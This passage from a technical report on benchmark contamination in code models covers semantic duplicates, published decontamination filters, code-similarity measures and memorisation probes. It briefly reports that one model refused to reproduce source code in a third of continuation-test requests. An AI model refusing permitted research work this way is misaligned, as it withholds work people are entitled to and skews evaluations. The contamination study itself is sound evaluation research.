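Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define duplicates more broadly. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. The search covered all of the post-training data, which teach a model to follow instructions, and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. Embedding this text took two days on eight H100 chips.

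For each MBPP and CodeForces task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 candidates from each of five data sets, either the 100 closest or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash flagged. All of the MBPP tasks and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their closest matches. Checking only the single closest match would have found a duplicate for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

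The judge's mistakes affect these figures in both directions. On pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues had labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces items that posed a more general version of the test problem, and 16.5% of those for MBPP, which makes the totals too low. It also called 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs duplicates. Each task has hundreds of candidates, and even 100 unrelated ones give a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The claim about every MBPP task therefore depends heavily on the second judge. The claim that duplicates of MBPP tasks are common is much safer, because about 40% of the candidates in the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than false alarms could produce.

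Near-verbatim restatements make up only 2.2% of these duplicate pairs for MBPP and 15.3% for CodeForces. More often, the two items state different problems that the same algorithm solves, as in 42.9% of the MBPP pairs and 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs. One duplicate of an MBPP task on sorting a dictionary is a short piece of Python with its instruction in Chinese. Another, for a task on the volume of a sphere, is a C function that returns the wrong answer because integer division in C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

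MBPP tasks are the sort of exercise found in any programming course, so a large collection of code is very likely to contain them. The 100% figure means that MBPP, like a snake game, can't test how a model handles unfamiliar problems, but it doesn't mean that somebody leaked the benchmark.

### Why the usual filters miss them

Developers do try to remove benchmark tasks from training data. Nearly all the methods they have disclosed compare text, typically by looking for shared sequences of 10 to 20 tokens, called n-grams. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had found:

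| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared 50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared 13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. This low figure is understandable, since these filters are meant to catch copies, and a Java program has hardly any text in common with an English description of a Python task. A filter strict enough to remove every semantic duplicate of MBPP would also remove a good part of elementary programming from the training data, which no developer would want. When a developer says it has decontaminated its data, an evaluator can therefore rule out very little beyond copies.

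Spiesberger and colleagues found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. A plain text search would have caught the duplicates. The Olmo team had reported a score on that benchmark and has since fixed the error.

### Do the duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues next tried to measure the effect on scores. They split a benchmark in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen tasks, and tested it on the original tasks of both halves. As a control they added a related benchmark, to see whether the model had learned something more general. For MBPP, where each half had 210 tasks, the control was HumanEval. The paper gives one starting score for both halves:

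| Fine-tuning material | Seen MBPP tasks | Unseen MBPP tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar items that were not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact duplicates raised scores on the seen tasks by almost 17 points and hardly helped on the unseen ones, as memorisation would predict. Semantic duplicates raised scores by about 9 points on the seen tasks and about 7 on the unseen ones, but the standard errors were around 3.4 points, so the gain on unseen tasks could be partly chance.

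The paper's main claim is that training on duplicates produces "shallow generalization", meaning that scores improve on unseen tasks from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The HumanEval results don't fit this claim, because training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. A likely reason is that the training material was good enough to teach a small model some Python. Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model, wrote several different solutions to each task and put a comment above each line of code. For programming, the experiment suggests that varied worked examples improve general skill at least as much as they inflate one score.

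The claim has more support on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The paper used 250 of its murder mysteries. Fine-tuning on either exact or semantic duplicates raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, while fine-tuning on similar items that weren't duplicates left it between 65% and 69%. Accuracy on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, stayed at about 28%. But random guessing scores about 24% there, so the puzzles may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement.

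The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on seen puzzles and 6.5 on unseen ones. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind of semantic duplicate lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Many of the unseen puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles, so its flat score is weak evidence that nothing transferred.

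All of these runs used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain. To estimate a realistic rate, Spiesberger and colleagues took the closest MBPP matches, which make up 0.1% of the data, and multiplied that share by the 40% of them that are duplicates. This gives 4 duplicates of a given task per 10,000 training items. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again after replacing 500 of these with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries.

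After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates outscored those trained without them on the unseen mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable, because there was no difference halfway through training and part of the later gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse.

This dose is natural only in a loose sense, because the rate comes from elementary Python tasks and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data. All 125 seen mysteries had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training material, and some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The experiment still shows that a benchmark score can rise by about ten points on tasks that no one has leaked, so deleting the leaked tasks and rescoring the rest may not remove the whole effect.

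### Counting public solutions when the data are closed

For most commercial models, an outsider can only find out what was public before the training cutoff. GitHub is the natural place to start for code, and its repository search accepts dates. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025, a search for the snake prompt could be:

`"snake game" in:name,description,readme language:javascript created:<2026-01-01`

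According to GitHub's *Searching for repositories*, this search looks for the phrase in each project's name, description and introductory file, and leaves out forks unless the user asks for them. It can't search the rest of a project's contents, so it misses a snake game in a folder of exercises called "homework". It also counts projects that have the right name but no working game. The date is when the author created the project, which may have been before they added the game. A single HTML file with inline code may be listed as HTML, so repeating the search with that language may find more projects. A report of the count should give the exact query and the day it was run, since authors delete and rename projects.

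Even an old and incomplete count is enough to show that Snake is a familiar task. A copy of GitHub's *snake game* page that seems to date from about 2019 lists 850 public projects tagged with that topic. Tagging is voluntary, so the true number was certainly higher, and people have written more snake games in the years since.

Other sites also have dated solutions. Rosetta Code's *Snake* page has a task much like the standing prompt, with complete programs in many languages. Haskell and Perl versions were already there in September 2016. Croonenbroeck (2020) published *Snake*, a version in the statistics language R, explicitly as a programming example. The one-sentence request that lgastako posted in 2023 came with its answer, so by then the prompt and program were public together. Any current model had ample opportunity to learn this game.

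If a test consists of ten small programs, the evaluator can run the same search for each and rank them by familiarity. The ranking is more useful than the totals, because nobody outside the company knows how many of those 850 projects its filters let through. It also helps prepare for comparing scores on tasks from before and after the cutoff. A low count can understate familiarity, because a game may be common under another name and synthetic training data never appear on GitHub.

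### Why a match doesn't prove recall

Finding a program in the training data doesn't show that the model can recall it. Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase failed some tasks whose solutions had ten or more close matches in the Stack. One task was to compute the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, but the model wrote a program that added up all the whole numbers below n. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part was understanding the description, and a stored solution doesn't help if the model doesn't connect it with the request.

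A match also does not show that the model used what it remembers. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer, and Gurioli and colleagues say that their system does not establish memorisation. They also limit the system to exact and renamed copies, because a program with larger changes may, like a template, draw on many sources and have no single original.

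Familiar tasks also tend to be easier. People publish more solutions to easy problems, as the CodeForces results suggest, so a model that had memorised nothing would still tend to score higher on familiar tasks. Riddell and colleagues could partly separate familiarity from difficulty because they had a second model with different training data. No such model exists for the snake prompt, since every large collection of public code will contain the game. The data check shows that the task is extremely familiar to all current models, so the check can't explain why one of them writes a better snake game than another.

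## Comparing a model's program with published ones

Once a tester has found published snake games, they can measure how much code the model's game shares with each of them. This comparison is quick to compute and needs no access to the training data. The result is hard to interpret, though, because any two snake games share some code, even when they were written independently.

### The procedure for one program

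The comparison has five steps:

1. Collect published snake games in the same programming language, and keep one copy of each.
2. Normalise every program, including the model's, by removing comments and spacing and replacing all names with a placeholder.
3. Compute the similarity between the model's program and each published one.
4. Note the highest score, and read the original text of that program, the nearest match, beside the model's.
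5. Find the nearest match of each published program among the others in the same way. These scores are the human baseline.

A tester can collect a few hundred games with a GitHub search. *V-GameGym* (2025), a game-programming benchmark, offers a method for collecting a larger set. It searched the Python files in two public code collections for "pygame", the name of a popular games library. For the standing prompt, the tester could search for HTML files that contain both "snake" and "canvas".

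The age of the published games matters because language models wrote many of the recent ones. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written code is statistically closer to other AI-written code than to human code, whichever model wrote it. A model's snake game may therefore closely match one from 2025 only because another model wrote the 2025 game. A human baseline needs games from before about 2021, when AI coding tools were rare. But a model can also recall an AI-written game from its training data, so a tester who wants to trace a possible source should also search everything published before the training cutoff and keep those results separate from the baseline.

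Plagiarism detectors for student code already do the normalising. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes one of them, JPlag, which converts each program into a stream of standard tokens, tries to cover one stream with pieces of the other, and gives a score from 0 to 1. Normalising discards unusual names and comments, which are some of the best evidence of copying, so the fourth step goes back to the original text.

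A larger collection is also more likely to contain a close match by chance, so the model's game and the baseline games should each be compared with the same number of published programs.

### What each measure finds and misses

Exact matching is the strictest measure. It fails if a single character differs, so it is useful for short stretches of code but will almost never flag a whole snake game.

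Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. To convert it to a similarity, the tester divides it by the length of the reference and subtracts the result from 1. This measure handles small changes well but reordering badly. If a model copied a 400-token game and swapped its two halves, the edit distance could be as high as 400, giving a similarity of zero.

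BLEU, which researchers first used to score machine translation, looks at sequences of one to four tokens:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the generated program's $n$-token sequences that also occur in the reference, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The generated program has length $c$ and the reference has length $r$, and the first factor lowers the score if the generated program is shorter. Four tokens of JavaScript may be only the start of a loop, so common idioms can raise BLEU a good deal without any copying.

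N-gram containment uses longer sequences. It is the share of a generated program's $n$-token sequences that also occur in a reference program:

$$C_n(P,R) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-token sequences in } P \text{ that also occur in } R}{\text{number of } n\text{-token sequences in } P}$$

Containment is asymmetric. If a model copies a 300-token snake game from a 3,000-token collection of arcade games, containment is 1. Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared sequences by all the sequences in either program, is about 0.1. Containment is better for finding copied material, but it also rises when the reference is very long or when the tester pools many references into one.

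All these measures compare text. To compare behaviour, the tester runs both programs on the same inputs and counts how often the outputs agree. For Snake, this means giving both games the same key presses and food positions and comparing the board after each step. Any two correct games will agree most of the time, so the informative steps are those where the rules leave a choice. For example, when the head moves into the cell the tail is about to leave, some programs end the game, and others remove the tail first and carry on. A shared bug would be stronger evidence of recall than a shared choice of rule.

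Researchers sort copied code into four types of clone, and each type needs a different measure:

| Type of clone | What differs | Example in a snake game | What still finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing and comments | A tutorial's code without its comments | Exact match, after removing comments and spacing |
| 2 | Names as well | `snake` becomes `trail` | Any text measure, after replacing names |
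| 3 | Some statements | An added high-score display | Edit distance or containment |
| 4 | Most of the code, but not the behaviour | The body as marks on a grid instead of a list | Agreement of outputs |

Even a good detector can miss type 3 clones if the changes are spread through the program. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) tested JPlag on copies of student programs with useless statements inserted throughout. For a tic-tac-toe assignment, the median similarity between a copy and its original fell to 5.3%, slightly below the figure for unrelated programs. With a defence against such insertions, JPlag's median rose to at least 97% for the Java assignments. Sound effects, touch controls and a score display could break up a game copied by a model in a similar way, even though they aren't meant to disguise it.

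### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's snake game has 400 tokens and the tester looks at every sequence of 12 consecutive tokens. The first sequence starts at token 1 and the last at token 389, so there are 389 sequences. If 210 of them also occur in a published game, containment is 210/389, or 54%.

The 54% overlap could come from a single run of 221 shared tokens or from eleven separate runs of about 20 tokens each. A single run that long would suggest copying, but the short runs could be standard code for reading the arrow keys or drawing a square. The tester should therefore report the longest run along with the percentage.

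The example also shows why names need replacing. Suppose the model had copied the whole published game but renamed one variable that occurs 30 times, about once every 13 tokens. Each renamed occurrence would break up to 12 sequences, so containment in the original text could fall from 100% to about 7%. Swapping the two halves of the game, which edit distance handled badly, would break only 11 sequences and leave containment at 97%.

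To interpret the 54%, the tester needs the human baseline. Suppose the tester has 200 published games and has found each one's nearest match among the others. If 80 of them have a containment of at least 54%, the model's game is no more derivative than many that people have written. If only two do, the model's game is unusually close to its nearest match, and the tester has good reason to suspect copying.

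### How alike are programs that people write?

Programs that people write independently can be very different even when they implement the same game. In the tic-tac-toe assignment, the programs averaged 236 lines of Java, and the median similarity across 188,805 pairs of unrelated programs was about 6%. For a shorter assignment on graph algorithms, the median was practically zero. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* argues that no universal threshold can separate copies from originals, because typical similarity varies so much between assignments.

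The 6% describes a typical pair of programs, so it can't be compared with the score of a model's nearest match. A student's nearest match among several hundred classmates would be much closer. The study had also removed known plagiarism, whereas many public snake games follow the same few tutorials. A baseline from GitHub therefore shows whether the model's game is more derivative than the average public one. To find out whether somebody could plausibly have written it independently, the tester would need games from people who worked without a tutorial, such as students in an exam.

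*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) shows how human copying can affect a baseline for prose. The researchers gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and looked for passages of at least 50 characters that appear word for word on the web. The baseline was human texts on the same tasks, posted after the models' training cutoffs and absent from the web data searched. On average, such passages made up between 7% and 15% of the models' text. The median for human texts was zero, but in film reviews the human average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised heavily. A baseline should therefore show the whole spread of scores, since a few copyists can distort the average.

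Aerni and colleagues also asked the models to write news articles about events from before and after the models' training cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so memorisation probably explains part of the overlap. This may not hold for code, which has stricter rules and fewer ways to say the same thing.

Language models' code often resembles human code less than one would expect if the models relied heavily on recall. *code_transformed* (2025) compared models' solutions to programming problems with a human solution to each problem, and found low similarity unless the prompt included the human solution. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's solutions were less similar to students' solutions than the students' were to each other. Neither result rules out recall, because a model might have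 copied a program outside the comparison.

Models' programs resemble one another. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, used a tool based on Winnowing to compare 20 correct solutions to each of 100 easy contest problems. The human solutions had a similarity score of zero for every problem, while the language models' solutions had extremely high scores. So 20 snake games from one model are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. If they all resemble the same tutorial, the model may simply produce one design most of the time.

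Programs can be similar for reasons unrelated to the game. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write one program for each of 126 invented games. The plagiarism detector Dolos scored each program's similarity to its nearest match among the others, and the median was 0.41. Much of the overlap was boilerplate for a library that all the programs used. If a snake game scores 0.41 against another snake game, most of that similarity could likewise come from the web page around the game.

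### When coincidence becomes implausible

The strongest test of what counts as copying comes from work on software licences. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave WizardCoder, an older model with public training data, the beginnings of 20,000 Python functions to complete, half from that data and half from outside it. The completions were generally closer to the original for functions in the training data, but some completions of unseen functions also had very high similarity scores, occasionally 1, a perfect match.

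Xu and colleagues then looked for a combination of features that occurred only with training functions. They settled on four conditions:

- the original function's body has more than 10 lines
- its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, is above 3
- the highest of three text similarity scores is above 0.6
- at least one comment is identical

All four conditions held for 24 of the functions in the training data and none of the unseen ones. In a repeat with new functions and a second model, 33 outputs met the conditions, all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then read the pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33.

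These conditions are good for confirming copying but can't rule it out, since so few of the training functions met them. They would also need to be stricter for Snake, because thousands of people have probably written "draw the snake" above the code that does it. An identical comment is strong evidence only in a more obscure function. For Snake, a matching joke, spelling mistake or explanation of an unusual design would be more convincing.

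Xu and colleagues also tested 14 models popular in 2024. The best performers produced code that met the conditions in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. They chose functions from widely copied files for the benchmark, so the rates for ordinary code are probably lower.

### The Copilot and AlphaCode checks

*GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021) compared 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub staff during a trial with Copilot's training code. An automatic filter found 473 suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code, counting brackets and punctuation marks as words. Removing repeats left 185. A GitHub engineer classed 144 of these as repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the obvious way to do something. The engineer called the other 41 recitations, which is about one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot.

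That is a very low rate, but it is less reassuring for Snake. Of the 41 recited passages, 35 occurred in more than a hundred files, and Copilot mostly recited when the user's file was still nearly empty. A request for a snake game also begins with an empty file and asks for a program that exists in thousands of versions. The check had no human baseline, so it can't show how often a programmer would have typed the same 60 words.

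In 2023, GitHub added a feature to Copilot that shows users the public code a suggestion matches. GitHub (2023) reported that less than 1% of suggestions matched public code, but that matches were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. Administrators can also use a filter that blocks suggestions of more than about 150 characters if they match public code. A tester should record whether that filter is on, because it can change the snake game that a user receives.

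Asking a model for original code may not be enough to avoid matches. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT's Java code was about as similar to code on GitHub with such a request as without it. But the similarity scores were close to zero in both cases, so the request could not have lowered them much.

DeepMind's check on AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, included a human baseline. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) took correct solutions to 16 unseen problems, some by people and some by the model, and found the longest stretch that each shared with the training data, ignoring spaces. The model's matches were slightly longer on average, but about 3% of the human solutions shared a stretch of over 600 characters with the contest programs in the training data, compared with less than 1% of the model's.

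Most of the shared text was boilerplate for reading input. One such block of 805 characters appeared in 1.66% of all human Python solutions. Without the human solutions for comparison, a match that long would have looked like strong evidence of copying. DeepMind's researchers also read 50 of the model's solutions closely and found no copied core logic. The text comparison ignored changes in spacing but not in variable names, so it would have missed much of a copy with renamed variables.

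An outside study of AlphaCode looked more worrying, partly because it had no baseline. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) compared 44 of AlphaCode's programs with up to 1,000 human solutions per problem and language, using the Jaccard similarity of three-token sequences. The most similar human program scored 0.56 on average for C++ and 0.50 for Python, and four of AlphaCode's programs were identical to a human one. On average, only 3.3% of the three-token sequences in the C++ programs and 8.9% in the Python programs appeared in none of the human solutions.

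Lertbanjongngam and colleagues concluded that AlphaCode mixes code from many people. The evidence is weak, because three-token matches are so short that almost any program would look like a mixture of a thousand others. They didn't run the same comparison on a human solution. The four identical programs all solved problems at one of the lowest difficulty levels in the study, where a solution may be only a few lines long. At least one of the study's 22 problems came from the set that DeepMind had kept out of training. If the others did too, the identical programs were coincidences.

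### Programs that behave alike but look different

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus and colleagues measured how common functional memorisation is in four open models: OLMo-3 32B, OLMo-3 7B, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. Each target model had trained on a particular set of code, and its reference model was an earlier version from before that stage of training.

The test functions were in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, with up to 5,000 from each data set. Both models received a function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, without the description of what the function should do, and completed the function with greedy decoding. A completion counted as near-verbatim if it met the BLEU threshold of 0.75, and as functionally equivalent if it gave the same result as the original on at least 80% of the test inputs. A function counted as memorised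 only if the target model's completion passed the test and the reference model's failed it.

Real code is difficult to run in isolation because it depends on other files, databases and web services. Meeus and colleagues gave each function to a coding agent, which built a suitable environment and designed ten inputs. This took two to five minutes per function on average and produced a usable result for about 90% of them. A simpler automated procedure worked for only 12.8% of the Python functions it was tested on.

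Near-verbatim memorisation occurred in 0.3% to 1.0% of functions, and functional memorisation that the text comparison missed occurred in 0.3% to 3.4%. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 had the highest rates, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder had the lowest. In one case, the target model completely reorganised the code but reproduced values that a programmer had assigned to particular cities. The code's BLEU score was only 0.26, but its output matched the original's on 80% of the inputs, while the output of the reference model's code never matched.

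For the larger OLMo-3, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions with similar text did not behave alike. Detecting both kinds of memorisation therefore requires comparing the text and running the programs. Having a language model read the two functions takes less work than running them. The best such judge found 68% of the functionally equivalent cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. But only about 2% of the functions were equivalent, so roughly two in five of its positive verdicts would be wrong.

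Each kind of match was associated with a different kind of duplicate in the training data. For Python functions and the larger OLMo-3, the average numbers were:

| How the model's version compared with the original | Duplicates with similar text | Duplicates with similar meaning but different text |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

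This pattern fits the idea that a model learns a template from many varied versions of a program, but learns the text itself from close copies. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and functions with many variants may also be easier to guess.

Comparing the target model with the reference model can both overcount and undercount memorised functions. The target model had trained on much more than the functions in the test, so it may have matched some of them because it had become a better programmer. Some of the functions were also already in the reference model's training data, and the test would not count any that both models had memorised.

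These rates don't apply to a snake game. Meeus and colleagues selected functions with distinctive logic that a company would want to keep secret, and only 7% to 10% of the functions they screened qualified. They told the screening model to exclude textbook algorithms, tutorials and homework, which would rule out nearly every public snake game.

### No direct measurement of Snake

No published study appears to have measured how closely models' snake games match public ones. *Magicoder* (2023) includes a snake game that its model wrote, as an example of a complex program, but doesn't compare it with existing code.

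The closest example to a direct comparison is a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *When Codex returns existing code verbatim*. One participant found that a Tetris game from Codex, OpenAI's early code model, borrowed heavily from a public tutorial, and that many of the differences were only in spacing. Another pointed to a second similar repository, and the first suggested that its author might have followed the same tutorial. The discussion covers one game from a long-superseded model, and nobody calculated a similarity score, but it does show that a model has produced a classic game with a recognisable source.

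The claim that current models recall their snake games therefore rests on inference. In its favour, the game is extremely common in public code, models memorise common text more readily, and Copilot recited most often in nearly empty files. But Snake has many variants, which makes a template more likely than an exact copy, and AlphaCode had fewer very long matches than human programmers did. Comparing some 20 games from each model with a few hundred snake games from before 2021, and finding the nearest match for each, would measure recall directly and take little work.

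## Testing what the model recalls without solving the task

A model's snake game may resemble a published one because the model recalls it or because both follow convention, and comparing the code often can't show which. A tester can instead ask the model for something that programming skill can't supply, such as the exact wording of the next comment in a particular file. A model that answers correctly must have remembered the comment or guessed it. To learn how often guesses succeed, the tester needs to ask the same kind of question, as a control, about material the model can't have seen, usually code written after its training cutoff.

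### Continuing a file from its opening lines

The usual check for verbatim recall is a continuation test, which needs only a published file and a similarity threshold, so it works on any commercial model that responds to the request. The tester could supply the first 40% of a Snake game published in 2015 and compare what the model writes next with the rest of the original. As with finished programs, only matches in odd details, such as the author's joke in the game-over message, are good evidence of recall. Even a clear positive result shows only that the model has stored this game, and the model may still write a different one when given the standing prompt.

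Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran the test on current models. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, consists of programming requests reconstructed from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Nearly all of the original code predates the models' training cutoffs, so they couldn't assume it was unseen. They gave each model the first 40% of a block of changed code and counted the continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. For comparison, they used other code from the same projects that also predated the cutoff. The last column compares the two within each project, so it isn't a simple subtraction:

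| Model | Benchmark code continued near-verbatim | Other code from before the cutoff | Difference within projects, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +1.6 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 (−2.1 to +1.7) |
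| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.1% | 0.0% | +1.2 (0.0 to +3.2) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 0.9% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.8) |

The other four models scored between 0% and 1.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 78 of 407 blocks (19%) near-verbatim, 27 of them exactly. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did no better on benchmark code than on code written after their cutoffs, so their rates are roughly what guessing would produce. Guessing can't plausibly explain 19%, and the three leading Claude models have clearly memorised a fair amount of code from these projects.

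However, no model recalled benchmark code measurably more often than other old code from the same projects. Most likely, the Claude models learned both from public repositories and nobody leaked the benchmark. But the intervals are wide, and the one for Opus 5.5 includes a difference of up to ten points. Cuadron and Gupta also point out that the test can't prove that a model never saw the code. In this benchmark, the models did not pass measurably more often on projects they had memorised.

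A low score on a continuation test is weak evidence that a model has not memorised the code. Claude Opus 5 refused to reproduce source code in a third of the requests, so its 14.1% covers only the rest. Small differences in layout can also hide memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) describes how Llama 3.1 added a line break after an opening bracket, which counted as a failure to reproduce the next five tokens. A model may also remember what a fix does but not its exact code. *BloomAPR* (2025) found that some recent models could rebuild an entire function from a fragment of a well-known bug, without internet access. But in all twelve set-ups the study tested, models reproduced the human fix exactly much less often than they produced a plausible repair.

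Results from code-repair benchmarks show that a high score can mislead without a control. One older model, CodeGen, correctly predicted 82% of the five-token sequences in Defects4J, a set of Java bugs that dates from 2014. The models in the 2024 study averaged 47% on new Java projects, so almost half of the sequences were predictable without having seen the file. Only the 35-point gap is evidence of memorisation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing*, likewise found more exact copies in ChatGPT's completions of Defects4J code than in its completions of a less widely used set of Python bugs.

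### Naming a file from the issue text

In a second test, the tester gives the model the project's name and an issue (a bug report or feature request), but none of the code, and asks which file needs changing to resolve it. Checking the answer requires a record of the real fix, which SWE-bench has for every task.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tried this with ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers had checked for fairness. OpenAI's o3 did best and named a correct file for 76% of the tasks. Some issues mention a file path or contain an import statement that gives it away, so Liang and colleagues also reported results without those. On the remaining tasks, o3's accuracy was:

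- 70% on SWE-bench Verified
- 63% on other tasks from SWE-bench
- 50% on recent issues from the same 12 projects
- 47% on issues from seven other popular Python projects

A correct answer proves only that the model knows how the project is organised. Anyone who works on Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, could guess where its code for checking usernames is. The drop from 70% to 50% within the same projects is better evidence that o3 remembered particular tasks, but it has other possible causes. Engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which would make the right file easier to guess, and some of the recent issues may concern files that did not exist when o3 was trained.

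A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues required an exact match, so a model that remembers the fix perfectly can still fail by naming the location the project later moved the file to.

They also ran two tests on code. In the first, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the model to write them again, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. Claude 4 Opus came closest to the originals. Of the five-token sequences it wrote, 34.9% also occurred in the human fix for Verified tasks, compared with 18.2% for recent issues from the same projects and 13.9% for other projects. Five tokens is a very short match, so the 34.9% is weak evidence by itself, but the difference again suggests that the model knew the benchmark's code better.

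In the second test, they gave the model only the lines just before a change and checked whether it wrote the changed lines exactly. The share of tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. They report this only for SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell how many matches were short, predictable lines that a model could have written without having seen them.

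### Giving the fix from a task's identifier

In the most demanding test, the tester gives the model only the task's identifier, such as `django__django-11099`, and perhaps a few words of the description. The tester asks for the reference fix, which is the change that the project's own programmers made. This works only for benchmarks whose tasks have public names. The identifier contains just a project name and a number, so a model that returns the regular expression used in the fix from the identifier alone can't have worked it out.

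OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large automated version of this test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. It could adapt to earlier answers and change its questions, the standing instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply.

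After each turn, a judge model noted how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, so a second judge checked each strong case for leaked answers. OpenAI's staff then read the strong cases the company published. OpenAI reports that every model it tested could reproduce a fix, or exact details of a description, for some tasks, but it doesn't say how many.

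The three published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash, Django 11099.** Given only the identifier, the model described a bug that let usernames end in a line break. It then produced the correct file, the line numbers and the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two regular expressions. Chance can't explain this.
- **GPT-5.2, Django 11451.** The hint was part of the description, about not querying the database when the username is missing. The model named the right file and function and added the condition `if username is None or password is None`. The hint said nothing about passwords, so that half of the condition points to memory. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the check before the lines that look for the username under another name, whereas the real fix put it after them. Programs that rely on the other name could no longer log anyone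 in.
- **Claude Opus 4.5, Astropy 13236.** The question mentioned an automatic conversion that the fix had stopped. The model named the file and the function and quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code under it word for word. The fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they had been in the source code of Astropy, an astronomy library, before anyone wrote the fix. The answer proves that the model had memorised part of Astropy, which it could have done without ever seeing the benchmark.

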